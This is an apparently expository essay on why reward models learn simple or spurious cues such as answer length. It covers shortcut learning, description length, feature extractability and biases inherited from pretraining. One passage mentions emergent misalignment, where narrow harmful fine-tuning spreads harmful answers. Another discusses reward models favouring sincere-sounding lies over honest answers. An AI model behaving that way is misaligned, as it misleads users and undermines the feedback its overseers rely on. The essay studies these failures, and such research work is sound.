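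### The nearest evidence

The closest tests of learning order involve value functions, which in reinforcement learning predict the total future reward from a given state. A value network, like a reward model, can output a single number. Yang and colleagues built a toy problem with one-dimensional states and simple rules but a jagged value function. A four-layer network fitted this function poorly after 400 passes through the data, even when trained directly on the true values. Tripling the depth did not help, but training the original network for 2,000 passes did, so it had enough capacity and needed more time. A network that first converted its input into waves of many frequencies fitted the function perfectly in 400 passes.

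Temporal-difference learning, which moves each value estimate towards the immediate reward plus the estimate for the next state, can have the opposite bias. When a table stores a separate value for every state, this method tends to learn the value function's global structure only late in training, according to *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Using a function approximator such as a neural network instead of a table works against this tendency because it favours smooth functions, as *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) explains. Reward models learn from fixed labels, so the direct training in the toy problem is the better comparison.

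Some experiments test reward models for blurring but don't track it over time. In *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected pairs of similar prompts with different right answers, such as questions about the primary colours in additive and in subtractive colour models. Reward models built on Meta's LLaMA-7B matched the right response to a prompt 53.6% of the time and the right prompt to a response 49.4% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and people scored about 82% on both tasks. The models' low scores could be due to blurring or to the training data. Each training pair contained two responses to the same prompt, so the models could have learned to score responses with little regard to the prompt.

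Training on more examples of exceptions seems to help models learn them. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) reports that preference models sometimes ignored added context, and performed much better after fine-tuning on pairs in which the context reverses the preference.

Reward models can also be too sharp. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes rewordings that preserve meaning but reverse which response scores higher. Such reversals would be hard to explain if the models were only too smooth over the space of words.

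### Similar words, different representations

"How do I kill a python?" and "How do I kill a Python process?" differ by one word and a capital letter, but a good language model probably represents them very differently. If a developer trains only the final layer of a reward model, the score is w · h(x), where w is the trained weights and h(x) is the pretrained model's internal state. The kernel is then exactly h(x) · h(z), which stays constant during training at any width. Those internal states determine how close two requests are, so a boundary that is sharp in word space can be smooth for the reward model, much as the fast wave on the flower-shaped curve was smooth in the plane.

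Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, found evidence for this with DPO. They trained the final layer of Llama-2-7B to answer whether it would say statements that either fit or contradict a given persona. The further apart the two groups of statements were in the pretrained model's internal states, the faster the loss fell. Among the five behaviours they compared, it fell fastest for "subscribes to Buddhism" and slowest for "subscribes to average utilitarianism". Both are specific doctrines, so breadth does not explain the difference. When they trained two behaviours together, the loss fell faster for the one with higher "priority", a quantity in their theory that depends on how far apart the behaviour's two groups of statements are and how well the difference between them aligns with the combined update.

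These yes-or-no tasks are much simpler than scoring free-form answers, and full fine-tuning would also change the internal states. Still, the results suggest a narrower prediction, that a reward model learns an exception late when the pretrained model represents the requests it covers much like ordinary ones.

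## When a simple cue beats the intended one

Learning an easy pattern first does no lasting harm if the network later learns the harder one, but networks often don't learn it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes image classifiers that seemed to recognise cows but failed when the cow stood on a beach, because they had learned to detect grass. Another network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and based its predictions on how common pneumonia was there.

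### What counts as a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues classify rules by the data they work on. An overfitted rule works on the training examples but fails on new examples from the same distribution. A shortcut works on both but fails under distribution shift, where the intended rule still works.

In one demonstration, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with this layout but no better than chance when the shapes swapped positions. It could have used shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller, and nothing in the training pictures favoured shape. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in an image, could not have used this shortcut.

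Geirhos and colleagues note that cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor. The Bradley-Terry loss is cross-entropy on preference labels, so the same concern applies to reward models trained with it.

They also argue that larger datasets rarely remove shortcuts. This is clearly right for the stars and moons, where position predicted every label, so a million more such pictures would have contained no evidence against it. In preference data, a simple cue usually doesn't predict every label. In the running example, the shorter answer was the more accurate one in 100 of the 1,000 pairs, and the question is how many such pairs a network needs to learn accuracy rather than length.

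### Networks that ignored a better feature

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah, Tamuly and colleagues built datasets in which they controlled how simple each feature was and how well it predicted the label. They measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary between the two classes. A linear feature needs only one piece, while a "seven-slab" feature, in which the classes alternate in seven stripes, needs six.

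In one dataset, each example had one linear feature and 49 five-slab features, and every feature predicted the label perfectly. To see which features the trained networks used, Shah and colleagues shuffled the values of some features among the test examples, which broke their connection with the labels. Accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the linear feature, but shuffling all the five-slab features had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. The networks could learn the five-slab features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the linear one was missing.

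Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in collages of a handwritten digit and a photograph, like those Teney and colleagues later used. One class combined zeros with cars and the other combined ones with trucks. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone. The team also proved that, for a network with one hidden layer and a simpler dataset, gradient descent puts almost all the weight on the linear feature.

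Using the simplest feature did not reduce these networks' accuracy on the training distribution, but in another experiment it did. There, the linear feature predicted only 95% of labels, while each of 49 seven-slab features predicted all of them. Shah and colleagues trained six architectures on 40,000 examples and kept the best of 180 combinations of training settings for each. Test accuracy was 94% to 95%, and shuffling the seven-slab features did not change it. When the data lacked the linear feature, the same architectures reached about 100%.

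Accuracy on the training examples was 98% to nearly 100%, above the 95% that the linear feature allows, so the networks had memorised most of the exceptions to the simple rule instead of learning the better rule. This may explain why training did not correct the problem. A memorised example contributes almost nothing to the gradient, which leaves little to push the network towards a different feature.

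*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* reports in its appendices that common remedies failed. Changing the optimiser, the activation function or the scale of the initial weights did not help, nor did dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Averaging the predictions of up to ten networks also failed, because the networks all relied on the same noisy feature and made the same mistakes.

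The referees for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the work, disagreed about how much it showed. One pointed out that it is always possible to construct a dataset on which a simplicity-biased method fails, and that the paper had not shown how realistic its datasets were. Another suspected that the cross-entropy loss was the cause, since earlier work had found that networks trained with a modified loss learn more than the simplest solution. These are fair objections to any claim about how often such failures happen, but the experiment does show that a network with enough capacity and data will not necessarily find the more predictive feature.

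### The cost of a rule in bits

Simplicity and accuracy can be measured in the same unit. Suppose two people have the same preference pairs, but only one of them knows which answers the annotator chose. Sending the choices one by one takes one bit per pair. The sender may save bits by first sending a rule that predicts the choices and then sending corrections. In an efficient code, a choice that the rule predicts with 95% confidence costs −log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.07 bits if the prediction is right and −log₂ 0.05 ≈ 4.3 bits if it is wrong. For N labels, the total is

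L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y_i | x_i),

where L(p) is the length of the rule p in bits, x_i is a pair and y_i is its label. This is the two-part description length, and the minimum description length (MDL) principle is to choose the rule that makes it smallest.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use this principle to predict which features a network will rely on. They start from the expected cost of a label, which has two parts:

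E[−log₂ p(y | x)] = H + D(p).

H is the entropy of the labels, the randomness that no rule can predict. D(p) is the average KL divergence of the rule's probabilities from the true ones, which equals the excess bits per label that the rule costs. Since H is the same for every rule, the best rule minimises

L(p) + N · D(p).

Plotted against N, each rule's cost is a straight line that starts at L(p) and rises by D(p) per label. If rule 1 is shorter and rule 2 predicts better, their lines cross at

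N* = (L₂ − L₁) / (D₁ − D₂).

Below N*, rule 2's better predictions have not yet saved enough bits to offset its extra length. If the two rules predict equally well, as shape and position did for the stars and moons, the lines never cross, and the shorter rule needs fewer bits in total however large the dataset becomes.

Nobody can compute the true length of a rule, so Marty and colleagues estimate it from how quickly a network learns. They shuffle every feature except one, so that only that feature predicts the labels. They train networks on larger and larger samples, using each network to predict the next batch of labels. Early labels take more bits to encode than later ones because the predictions are worse. The estimate of L(p) is the total number of extra bits, compared with encoding the same labels using the fully trained network. A rule counts as short if the network can learn it from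 a few examples.

### An experiment with coloured digits

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on a task with 280,000 images of handwritten digits, in which a network had to classify each digit as below five or at least five. They trained small networks from scratch on samples of different sizes, then shuffled one feature at a time to see which features each network used.

In the first scenario, the digit's colour matched the label in 75% of the images, with green for small digits and red for large ones. The colours were reversed in the rest. Colour was easier to learn than shape, but shape always predicted the label correctly. Networks trained on small samples relied on colour, and those trained on larger samples relied on shape.

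The second scenario made the intended feature the simpler one. Marty and colleagues now reversed the colour code in half the images, so colour alone did not predict the label. They also flipped 15% of the labels at random, which limited a rule based on shape to 85% accuracy. But each image carried a watermark, a column of pixels showing one of 100 random patterns. Fifty patterns appeared only with the normal colour code and fifty only with the reversed one. A network that memorised which code went with each pattern could therefore use colour to predict the label. Because the colours were based on the labels after the flips, this rule also predicted the flipped labels.

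The networks relied on shape most at intermediate sample sizes. With more data, they shifted to the watermarks, which improved accuracy on the training distribution but would fail on images with new patterns.

The predicted crossing points matched the sample sizes at which the networks' main feature changed. Marty and colleagues repeated the comparison with noisier features and with between 1 and 100 watermark patterns for each colour code. The correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. Networks switched away from colour sooner when it was less reliable, and away from shape sooner when the labels contained more errors. They needed more data to use larger sets of watermarks.

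The theory thus predicts that a network will learn the robust rule only within a window of dataset sizes. With less data it will learn the shortcut, and with more it will learn a more complex rule that relies on peculiarities of the training data. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the amount of training data can sometimes make a network more robust. However, the two ends of the window come from separate experiments, since the second scenario had no simple shortcut.

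The high correlation is also less surprising than it looks, because Marty and colleagues estimated each rule's length from how quickly a network learned it, then predicted the behaviour of the same kind of network. The test is still informative, because they measured each feature alone and predicted what would happen when several were available. But it does not show that networks favour programs that are short by any measure independent of the network.

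### Three rules for one annotator

The same calculation applies to accuracy and length, again with invented percentages. As before, the more accurate answer is also the longer one in 90% of pairs, but the annotator now chooses the less accurate answer in a random-looking 5% of cases. "Prefer accurate" matches 95% of the labels. "Prefer long" matches 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86%, where the second term counts the pairs in which the annotator mistakenly chose the longer answer.

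The third rule is "predict this annotator, mistakes included". Perhaps the annotator tends to believe confident claims about medicine, which makes some of the mistakes predictable. This rule matches 97% of the labels. Suppose the three rules take 50, 500 and 1,500 bits to describe.

A rule that matches a share m of the labels, and is equally confident about all of them, costs

h(m) = −m log₂ m − (1 − m) log₂(1 − m)

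bits per pair. This gives about 0.584 bits for length, 0.286 for accuracy and 0.194 for the annotator model. If part of the labelling is pure chance, these figures include some bits that no rule could save, but that part is the same for all three and does not affect the comparison. The total costs in bits are as follows.

| Preference pairs | "Prefer long" | "Prefer accurate" | "Predict this annotator" |
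|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 634 | 786 | 1,694 |
| 5,000 | 2,971 | 1,932 | 2,472 |
| 20,000 | 11,735 | 6,228 | 5,388 |

The accuracy rule gives a shorter total description than "prefer long" above 450 / 0.298, or about 1,500 pairs. The annotator model gives a shorter description than the accuracy rule above 1,000 / 0.092, or about 10,900 pairs. With fewer than about 120 pairs, memorising the labels gives the shortest description, because even "prefer long" takes more space than listing them.

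At the first boundary, where there are few pairs, simplicity bias therefore works against the developers by favouring length over accuracy. At the second, with more pairs, it helps them by favouring accuracy over a faithful copy of the annotator's errors. Removing the bias would weaken both effects. If the developers want accuracy, collecting more labels from the same annotator helps only up to a point.

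Dividing the work among annotators could move the second boundary. If ten annotators each make different predictable mistakes, and describing each person's mistakes takes 1,000 bits, the copy requires 10,500 bits and becomes worthwhile only at about 109,000 pairs. But if all ten believe the same confident claims, one description covers everyone and the boundary does not move.

The first boundary depends on how often the annotator errs and how many pairs are counterexamples (pairs in which the shorter answer is more accurate). In the next table, the rules are again 50 and 500 bits long.

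| Annotator errors | Counterexamples | Labels matched by length | Labels matched by accuracy | Accuracy is cheaper above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 90% | 100% | 960 pairs |
| 5% | 10% | 86% | 95% | 1,510 pairs |
| 10% | 10% | 82% | 90% | 2,130 pairs |
| 20% | 10% | 74% | 80% | 4,290 pairs |
| 5% | 5% | 90.5% | 95% | 2,700 pairs |
| 5% | 2% | 93.2% | 95% | 6,250 pairs |
| 5% | 1% | 94.1% | 95% | 12,100 pairs |

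Errors delay the switch because they make each counterexample less informative. At an error rate of 20%, one counterexample in five is mislabelled and supports length. Rarer counterexamples delay the switch because the two rules disagree less often. When only 1% of pairs are counterexamples, the first boundary lies beyond the second, so accuracy is never the favoured rule. The favoured rule changes directly from length to the annotator model at about 11,200 pairs.

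With an error rate of 5%, raising the share of counterexamples from 2% to 10% reduces the number of pairs needed from 6,250 to about 1,500. A developer who suspects a particular shortcut may therefore gain more by seeking out pairs that contradict it than by collecting many more ordinary pairs.

The example forces a choice among three separate rules, but a real reward model can add up points for both accuracy and length. The networks in the coloured-digit experiment also shifted gradually from one feature to another. Near the boundary between two rules, a blend of them is more likely than an abrupt switch.

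### How closely networks match an ideal compressor

These calculations assume that a network ends up with the rule with the shortest total description. Some of the best evidence for a similar trade-off comes from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), which studied how transformers learn from examples in their input. In one of its three tasks, each training sequence listed inputs and noisy outputs from one of D hidden linear formulas, and the transformer had to predict the next output.

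A transformer can solve this task in two ways. It can memorise the D formulas and work out which one applies, or it can estimate the formula afresh from the examples in the sequence. The second method is simpler and also works for formulas outside the training set, but the first predicts the training sequences better. For intermediate values of D, transformers began with the general method and later changed to the memorised formulas. Wurgaft and colleagues modelled the odds between the two methods after N training steps as

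log(odds of memorising) = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − log 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β).

Here ΔL is the advantage of memorising in average loss, and K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and general methods. The team estimated these complexities by running ordinary compression software on the code and data for each method, so the estimates did not depend on how fast a transformer learned. They fitted only α, β and γ to the transformers' behaviour. Across many variants of the linear task, the model explained an average of 97% of the variation in the transformers' predictions, and about as much on the other two tasks.

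An ideal compressor would have α = 0 and β = 1. The transformers departed from this in two ways. The first was that α was above zero, so evidence accumulated more slowly than the amount of training. This can move the boundaries a long way. If evidence in the running example grew as N^0.8, another invented figure, the switch to accuracy would come at about 9,400 pairs instead of 1,500, and the switch to the annotator model at about 111,000 instead of 10,900.

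The other departure was that the fitted β fell as the transformers' layers became wider, so larger networks penalised complexity less and switched to memorising sooner. If reward models behave similarly, a larger one would switch from rewarding length to rewarding accuracy after less data, but would also begin to copy the annotator's errors sooner. However, these results come from small transformers that could use either of two known methods, and Wurgaft and colleagues accept that their assumed link between program length and complexity for a transformer is too simple.

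Shah and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with ideal compression. In their experiment with the noisy linear feature, a tenth of the examples lay in a central zone where that feature didn't help predict the label, so each of those labels took one bit to encode. Relying on the feature therefore added an average of 0.1 bits per example. A seven-slab rule takes longer to describe because it has a few more cuts, and their positions may need to be specified more precisely. Even if this took an extra 1,000 bits, an ideal compressor would have switched to the seven-slab rule by 10,000 examples, but the networks were trained on 40,000 and never switched.

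The seven-slab rule might still be complex by Marty and colleagues' measure, if a network needs thousands of examples to find the stripes. Shah and colleagues did not measure this. If that is the explanation, the theory still holds, but only if complexity is measured by how hard a rule is for the network to learn.

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, tested whether gradient descent would keep a short, perfect solution if training started from one. They took small recurrent networks that exactly predicted simple artificial languages, such as strings of some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s, and continued training them. On this language, ordinary gradient descent raised the length of the encoded weights from 274 bits to 5,524 while shortening the encoding of the training data by fewer than three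 bits. Penalties on large weights did not prevent this. An evolutionary search that explicitly minimised description length mostly kept the perfect networks or found shorter ones that did almost as well.

The rise of more than 5,000 bits exaggerates the change in the networks' behaviour. Abudy and colleagues write each weight as an exact fraction, so a tiny shift from 1/2 to 0.50013 adds many bits even if the output hardly changes. Rounding the weights might remove much of the increase, and on this language the networks' predictions for new strings became less than 1% worse. Still, gradient descent did not tend to return to the short solution, whereas an ideal compressor would have stayed there.

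The rule a network learns also depends on its starting weights, whereas an ideal compressor would choose the same rule from any starting point. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah and colleagues first trained a network on seven-slab features alone, then added a linear feature. Before training further, they mixed the trained weights with random ones in different proportions. The network used only the linear feature when at least half the mixture was random. With a larger share of trained weights, it still relied partly on the slabs, though less than before. Starting weights may therefore matter for reward models too, since they begin as pretrained language models.

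## How pretraining changes which features are easy

A reward model starts from a pretrained language model, so how easily it learns to reward a feature depends partly on how hard that feature is to find in the language model's internal states.

### Measuring extractability

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some property of a text from a language model's internal states, while the language model stays fixed. A probe's accuracy is a poor measure of how easy the property is to find. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) showed this with ELMo, an early pretrained language model. One probe predicted each word's part of speech. Another predicted a tag picked at random for each word in the vocabulary, which nothing in ELMo's training would have led it to represent. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe for random tags was more accurate,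 at 96.3% against 93.7%.

Description length separated the tasks correctly, with about 173,000 bits for parts of speech and 302,000 for the random tags. One layer up, the figures were 96,000 and 515,000. To calculate them, Voita and Titov used much the same procedure that Marty and colleagues later used to estimate the length of a rule. They encode a first block of t₁ labels without any model, train the probe on it, use its predictions to encode the next block, and so on. The total is

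L = t₁ · log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(labels in block i + 1 | internal states),

where K is the number of possible labels and p_i is the probe after i blocks. A feature has high extractability for a given model when L is small.

Suppose a sender transmits 800 yes-or-no labels in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 400. The first block takes 100 bits for any feature. A probe for length learns quickly, so the later blocks might take 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02 bits per label, for a total of 128 bits. A probe for accuracy learns slowly, so its later blocks might take 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 bits per label, for a total of 490 bits. Both probes could end up equally accurate with enough data.

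### Extractability and counterexamples

Extractability may explain the old puzzle of why BERT, a language model from Google, relied on word overlap after fine-tuning even though it had access to a better feature. When fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another, BERT treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", because the sentences share all their words. Yet probes could recover who did what to whom from BERT's internal states with more than 90% accuracy. The training data also supported using this better feature, since only 90% of the examples with this overlap were real implications, the same split as between accuracy and length in the running example.

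Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed that two quantities predict such outcomes. One is the share of counterexamples, meaning training examples with the spurious feature but without the target feature that determines the label. The other is relative extractability,

MDL(spurious) / MDL(target),

where MDL is the description length of a classifier for each feature. A ratio above 1 means that the target is easier to detect. Unlike Voita and Titov, they let the whole language model change while it learned to detect the feature, which is closer to what happens in fine-tuning.

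Lovering and colleagues built 20 datasets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In one, the target feature was subject-verb agreement, and the spurious feature was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" is a counterexample because it has the singular noun but is ungrammatical. Each training set began with 2,000 sentences that had both features or neither. They then added counterexamples at rates from 0.1% to 50%, and recorded the lowest rate at which a model classified new sentences almost perfectly.

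The easier the target was to extract, the fewer counterexamples the models needed. The rank correlation between the ratio and the required rate was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was much easier than the spurious feature, models tended to use it even without counterexamples. BERT and T5 detected every target with over 99% accuracy when the researchers tested it in isolation, so lack of capacity does not explain their failures.

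The correlation is weakest for GPT-2, which of these models is the most like the ones developers now turn into reward models. Lovering and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not establish causation, since features that differ in extractability differ in other ways too. *MultiContrievers* (2024) cites a similar finding, that the extractability of gender in language models predicts their gender bias when they classify biographies.

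Extractability after fine-tuning is a less reliable guide to which features a model uses. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) reports that methods for reducing a model's reliance on shortcuts can make those shortcuts easier to extract. So if a probe finds a feature in a finished reward model, a developer can't conclude that the model uses it.

### The same test with reinforcement learning

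In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) asked whether the pattern also holds when a model learns from rewards instead of labels. They had the smallest version of GPT-2 continue the openings of film reviews, and a separate classifier scored the sentiment of each continuation. Positive continuations earned a high reward if the prompt contained the target feature, and negative continuations did otherwise.

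The features were short prefixes or small changes to the prompt. When the training data had no counterexamples, every prompt had both features or neither, so a policy could earn full reward by following either one. Cruz and colleagues then tested the policies on prompts with only one of the two features. Average reward on these prompts rose with relative extractability, as the hypothesis predicts.

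The next experiment varied the share of counterexamples among 24,576 training prompts. The last column below gives the share of counterexamples at which policies earned a high reward on new prompts that had only the spurious feature.

| Target feature | Spurious feature | MDL of spurious (bits) | MDL of target (bits) | Ratio | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hyphen | Even number of spaces | 897 | 159 | 5.64 | None |
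| Dollar sign at the start | Hash sign | 169 | 107 | 1.58 | None |
| Dollar sign, after any hash sign | Hash sign | 169 | 127 | 1.33 | None |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | Opening "A" | 113 | 174 | 0.65 | 1% |
| High rating out of ten | The word "review" or similar after the rating | 117 | 207 | 0.57 | 5% |
| Even number of spaces | Opening hyphen | 171 | 907 | 0.19 | 50% |

The thresholds are rough, and the overall direction is clearer than any formula fitted to it. Cruz and colleagues tried only 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%, so the true threshold for the last task could be anywhere between 20% and 50%. They had designed that task's target to be practically impossible to extract. The ratios for the two tasks above it differ by 0.08, while repeated measurements of each varied by about 0.05, so the jump from 1% to 5% may be partly due to other differences between the tasks.

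With more counterexamples, the policies learned to disregard the spurious feature when it appeared alone, but often did not learn to follow the target when only the target was present. They clearly improved at following the target alone only on the rating task. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the policies may have learned a separate response to each type of training prompt. On the space-counting task, a high share of counterexamples reduced the reward on prompts with both features, perhaps because the policy learned to write negative text whatever the prompt.

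*Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (2020) found something similar in supervised learning. Training on counterexamples improved performance on similar examples, but the models still failed on examples that contained only the stronger feature. A reward model trained on many long, false answers might likewise learn to give them low scores without learning to give short, true answers high ones.

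These experiments have other limits. Each had only one target feature and one spurious feature. Cruz and colleagues discarded runs in which the policy did badly on prompts with neither feature, reasoning that developers would not use such a policy either. They did find similar results with GPT-2 Large, with a task based on toxic language, and with a 15-million-parameter transformer that generated digits. No one appears to have published a replication on a substantially larger model.

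The reward in these experiments always depended on the target feature, so the shortcut arose in the policy, and a perfect reward model would not have prevented it. Lovering and colleagues' experiments are more similar to reward model training, because both add an output layer to a language model and train it on labels.

### What reward models inherit

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, that real reward models carry over preferences from the language models they start from. They studied ten leading reward models, four built on Google's Gemma and six on Meta's Llama. Each model scored hundreds of one-word answers to 54 variations of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The researchers used lists from psychology to sort the words into "agency", which covers individual goals such as freedom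 and success, and "communion", which covers relationships such as love and friendship.

For the question about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed for the question about the worst thing. The differences were moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. Among the ten highest-scoring words for the Gemma-based models, an average of five concerned communion and none concerned agency. For the Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 for communion and 2.3 for agency.

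Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that the original language models gave to these words. They also used the formula behind DPO, in which the log-ratio of two policies acts as an implicit reward. The reward that would turn Gemma into Llama is, up to a constant for each prompt, proportional to

log[π_Llama(y | x) / π_Gemma(y | x)].

They weighted this quantity by the average of the two probabilities, to exclude words that neither model would produce. For the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

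The ten reward models also differed in their training data and size, so Christian and colleagues trained new ones under identical conditions from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. With a second dataset, more pairs narrowed the gap further, and about 100,000 largely closed it. But reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both other families after 100,000 pairs. A gap also remained between Llama- and Gemma-based models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs, although that team used a method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities.

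The experiment trained the new reward models with low-rank adaptation, which saves compute by training only small matrices added to the base model. Training every weight might have erased more of the original preferences. One-word answers are also a narrow test. And preference pairs probably contain little evidence about whether love is greater than freedom, so the experiment shows that inherited preferences can persist where the data has little evidence, but not that they can override labels that clearly contradict them.

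Reward models also slightly favor text from their own model family. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had reward models with different base models rank eight language models' responses to 977 prompts. The reward models ranked responses from their own base model, or a close relative of it, slightly higher than other reward models did. Differences in quality can't explain this, because every reward model scored the same text. The effect was statistically significant and appeared with each of two sets of preference data.

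In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured style more finely, by how much more probable a response was under one language model than under a panel of others. Across five reward models, the correlation between this measure and the reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, and it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. They suspect that some of this correlation comes from the preference data, because language models wrote many of the responses in it. Their result is therefore weaker evidence of inheritance than Malik and colleagues' comparison.

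The pretrained model also influences how fine-tuning generalises. Training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as risky financial advice, can make its answers to unrelated questions harmful too, though some questions are affected much more than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal states before this training predicted 20% to 50% of the variation between questions afterwards. The fine-tuned models' scores also correlated with the pretrained model's, at about 0.3 on average. Some of the predictive power may come from the topic of each question, which the internal states also encode.

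### Honest or honest-sounding

If a language model already distinguishes honest answers from dishonest ones, pretraining could help a reward model learn to reward honesty, as people intended. The argument that human values are natural concepts relies on the same possibility. But if the language model detects a sincere tone even more easily, pretraining could make the reward model more likely to reward that tone instead.

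The running example shows how both effects could occur together. Without pretraining, "prefer long" took 50 bits, "prefer accurate" took 500 and "predict this annotator" took 1,500. Suppose a pretrained model reduces the accuracy rule to 150 bits and leaves the others unchanged. Accuracy then has the lowest total bit count from about 340 pairs, instead of 1,500, until about 14,700. But a model that represents what is true may also represent what people find convincing. If the annotator rule falls to 300 bits, it overtakes accuracy at about 1,600 pairs instead of 14,700. Pretraining would then have reduced the data needed to reach the intended rule, but also greatly reduced the data at which the annotator rule replaces it.

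Malik and colleagues' results somewhat support the hopeful reading. They trained reward models from different base models on the same combined preference data, then tested whether each could pick the correct answer out of four. On mathematics, a reward model built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a family known for its mathematical ability, scored 71.6%, while one built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 61.7%. The Qwen-based model also matched one built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored 69.9%. With only 183 questions, a difference of a few points means little, but the ten-point difference suggests that knowledge in the base model can make correctness easier to reward.

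Other evidence fits the pessimistic reading. When Fein and colleagues added a phrase of doubt to correct answers, reward models' accuracy in ranking them above incorrect ones fell by an average of 22.6%. The models also tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it included an admission of uncertainty, although the admission made it more honest. However, annotators may have favoured confident answers in the training data, so these results do not establish that pretraining was responsible.

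To separate the two readings, researchers would need answers in which honesty and tone vary independently. They could pick questions that a language model reliably answers correctly, have it answer some truthfully and others falsely, and rewrite both kinds in sincere and evasive tones. They could measure the description length of each feature in several base models, using data in which the other feature is uninformative. They would then train a reward model from each base model on the same preference pairs, in which honesty and a sincere tone usually go together, and vary the share of counterexamples.

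The decisive test would use answers that are either honest or sincere in tone, but not both. If pretraining makes honesty easy enough to extract, reward models should score honest answers in an evasive tone above lies in a sincere tone, even after training with few counterexamples. If it makes tone even easier to extract, they should score the sincere-sounding lies higher until counterexamples become common. To test causation, Lovering and colleagues suggest training the base model on an intermediate task that changes a feature's extractability, then checking whether the fine-tuned model's reliance on that feature also changes.

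The probes could mislead. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses an objection by Levinstein and Herrmann that a successful probe may have found something that was only correlated with the intended feature in the probe's training data. Balancing tone removes one such correlation, but honesty also correlates with popular belief, since most people would reject most lies about well-known facts. The test would therefore need questions that the language model can answer correctly but most people get wrong.

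## Why preference training puts weight on spurious features

Even a reward model that detects accuracy and length equally well may give some weight to length. Moya and colleagues analyze a case where neither feature is simpler than the other and trace this weight to the statistics of the preference pairs. They study DPO, but their analysis also covers training a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss, which is the special case where β = 1 and the starting weights are zero.

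### The weights that training reaches

Suppose a response's score is a weighted sum of its features. For each pair, let d be the preferred response's features minus the rejected response's, and let w be the change in the weights since the start of training. The loss on the pair is

−log σ(β w · d),

and the gradient of the average loss is

−β · E[(1 − σ(β w · d)) · d].

At the start, w = 0 and σ is ½ for every pair, so the gradient is −(β/2)m, where m = E[d] is the average difference between preferred and rejected responses. The first step therefore moves the weights in the direction of m. If preferred answers are longer on average, length gains weight on that step, regardless of why they are longer.

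To find where training ends, Moya and colleagues replace 1 − σ(z) with the straight line ½ − z/4. The error is below 0.02 while z stays between −1 and 1, and reaches about 0.12 at 2. The gradient then becomes

−(β/2)m + (β²/4)Sw, with S = E[d dᵀ].

The diagonal of the matrix S contains the mean square of each feature difference, and the other entries measure how strongly the differences go together. The gradient is zero at

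w = (2/β) S⁻¹ m.

Suppose accuracy is the intended feature and length is the spurious one, with β = 1 and m = (0.10, 0.08). Both mean squares are 1 and the cross term is 0.6, so more accurate answers tend to be longer. The formula gives accuracy a weight of 0.1625 and length a weight of 0.0625. Length has 80% as much weight as accuracy after the first step and 38% as much at the end.

This weight does no harm as long as length keeps the same relation to accuracy. If the average length difference changes from 0.08 to −0.08 in use, the better answer's average lead falls from 0.021 to 0.011 points. Moya and colleagues split the shortfall after such a shift into a part due to the finite sample and a part due to the weights that training converges to. Collecting more pairs shrinks only the first part.

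### Mean bias and leakage

With two features and mean squares of 1, the spurious weight is

w_length = (2/β) · (m_length − c · m_accuracy) / (1 − c²),

where c is the cross term. The part that contains m_length is what Moya and colleagues call *mean bias*, and it contributes 0.25 in the example. The part that contains m_accuracy is *correlation leakage*, and it contributes −0.1875.

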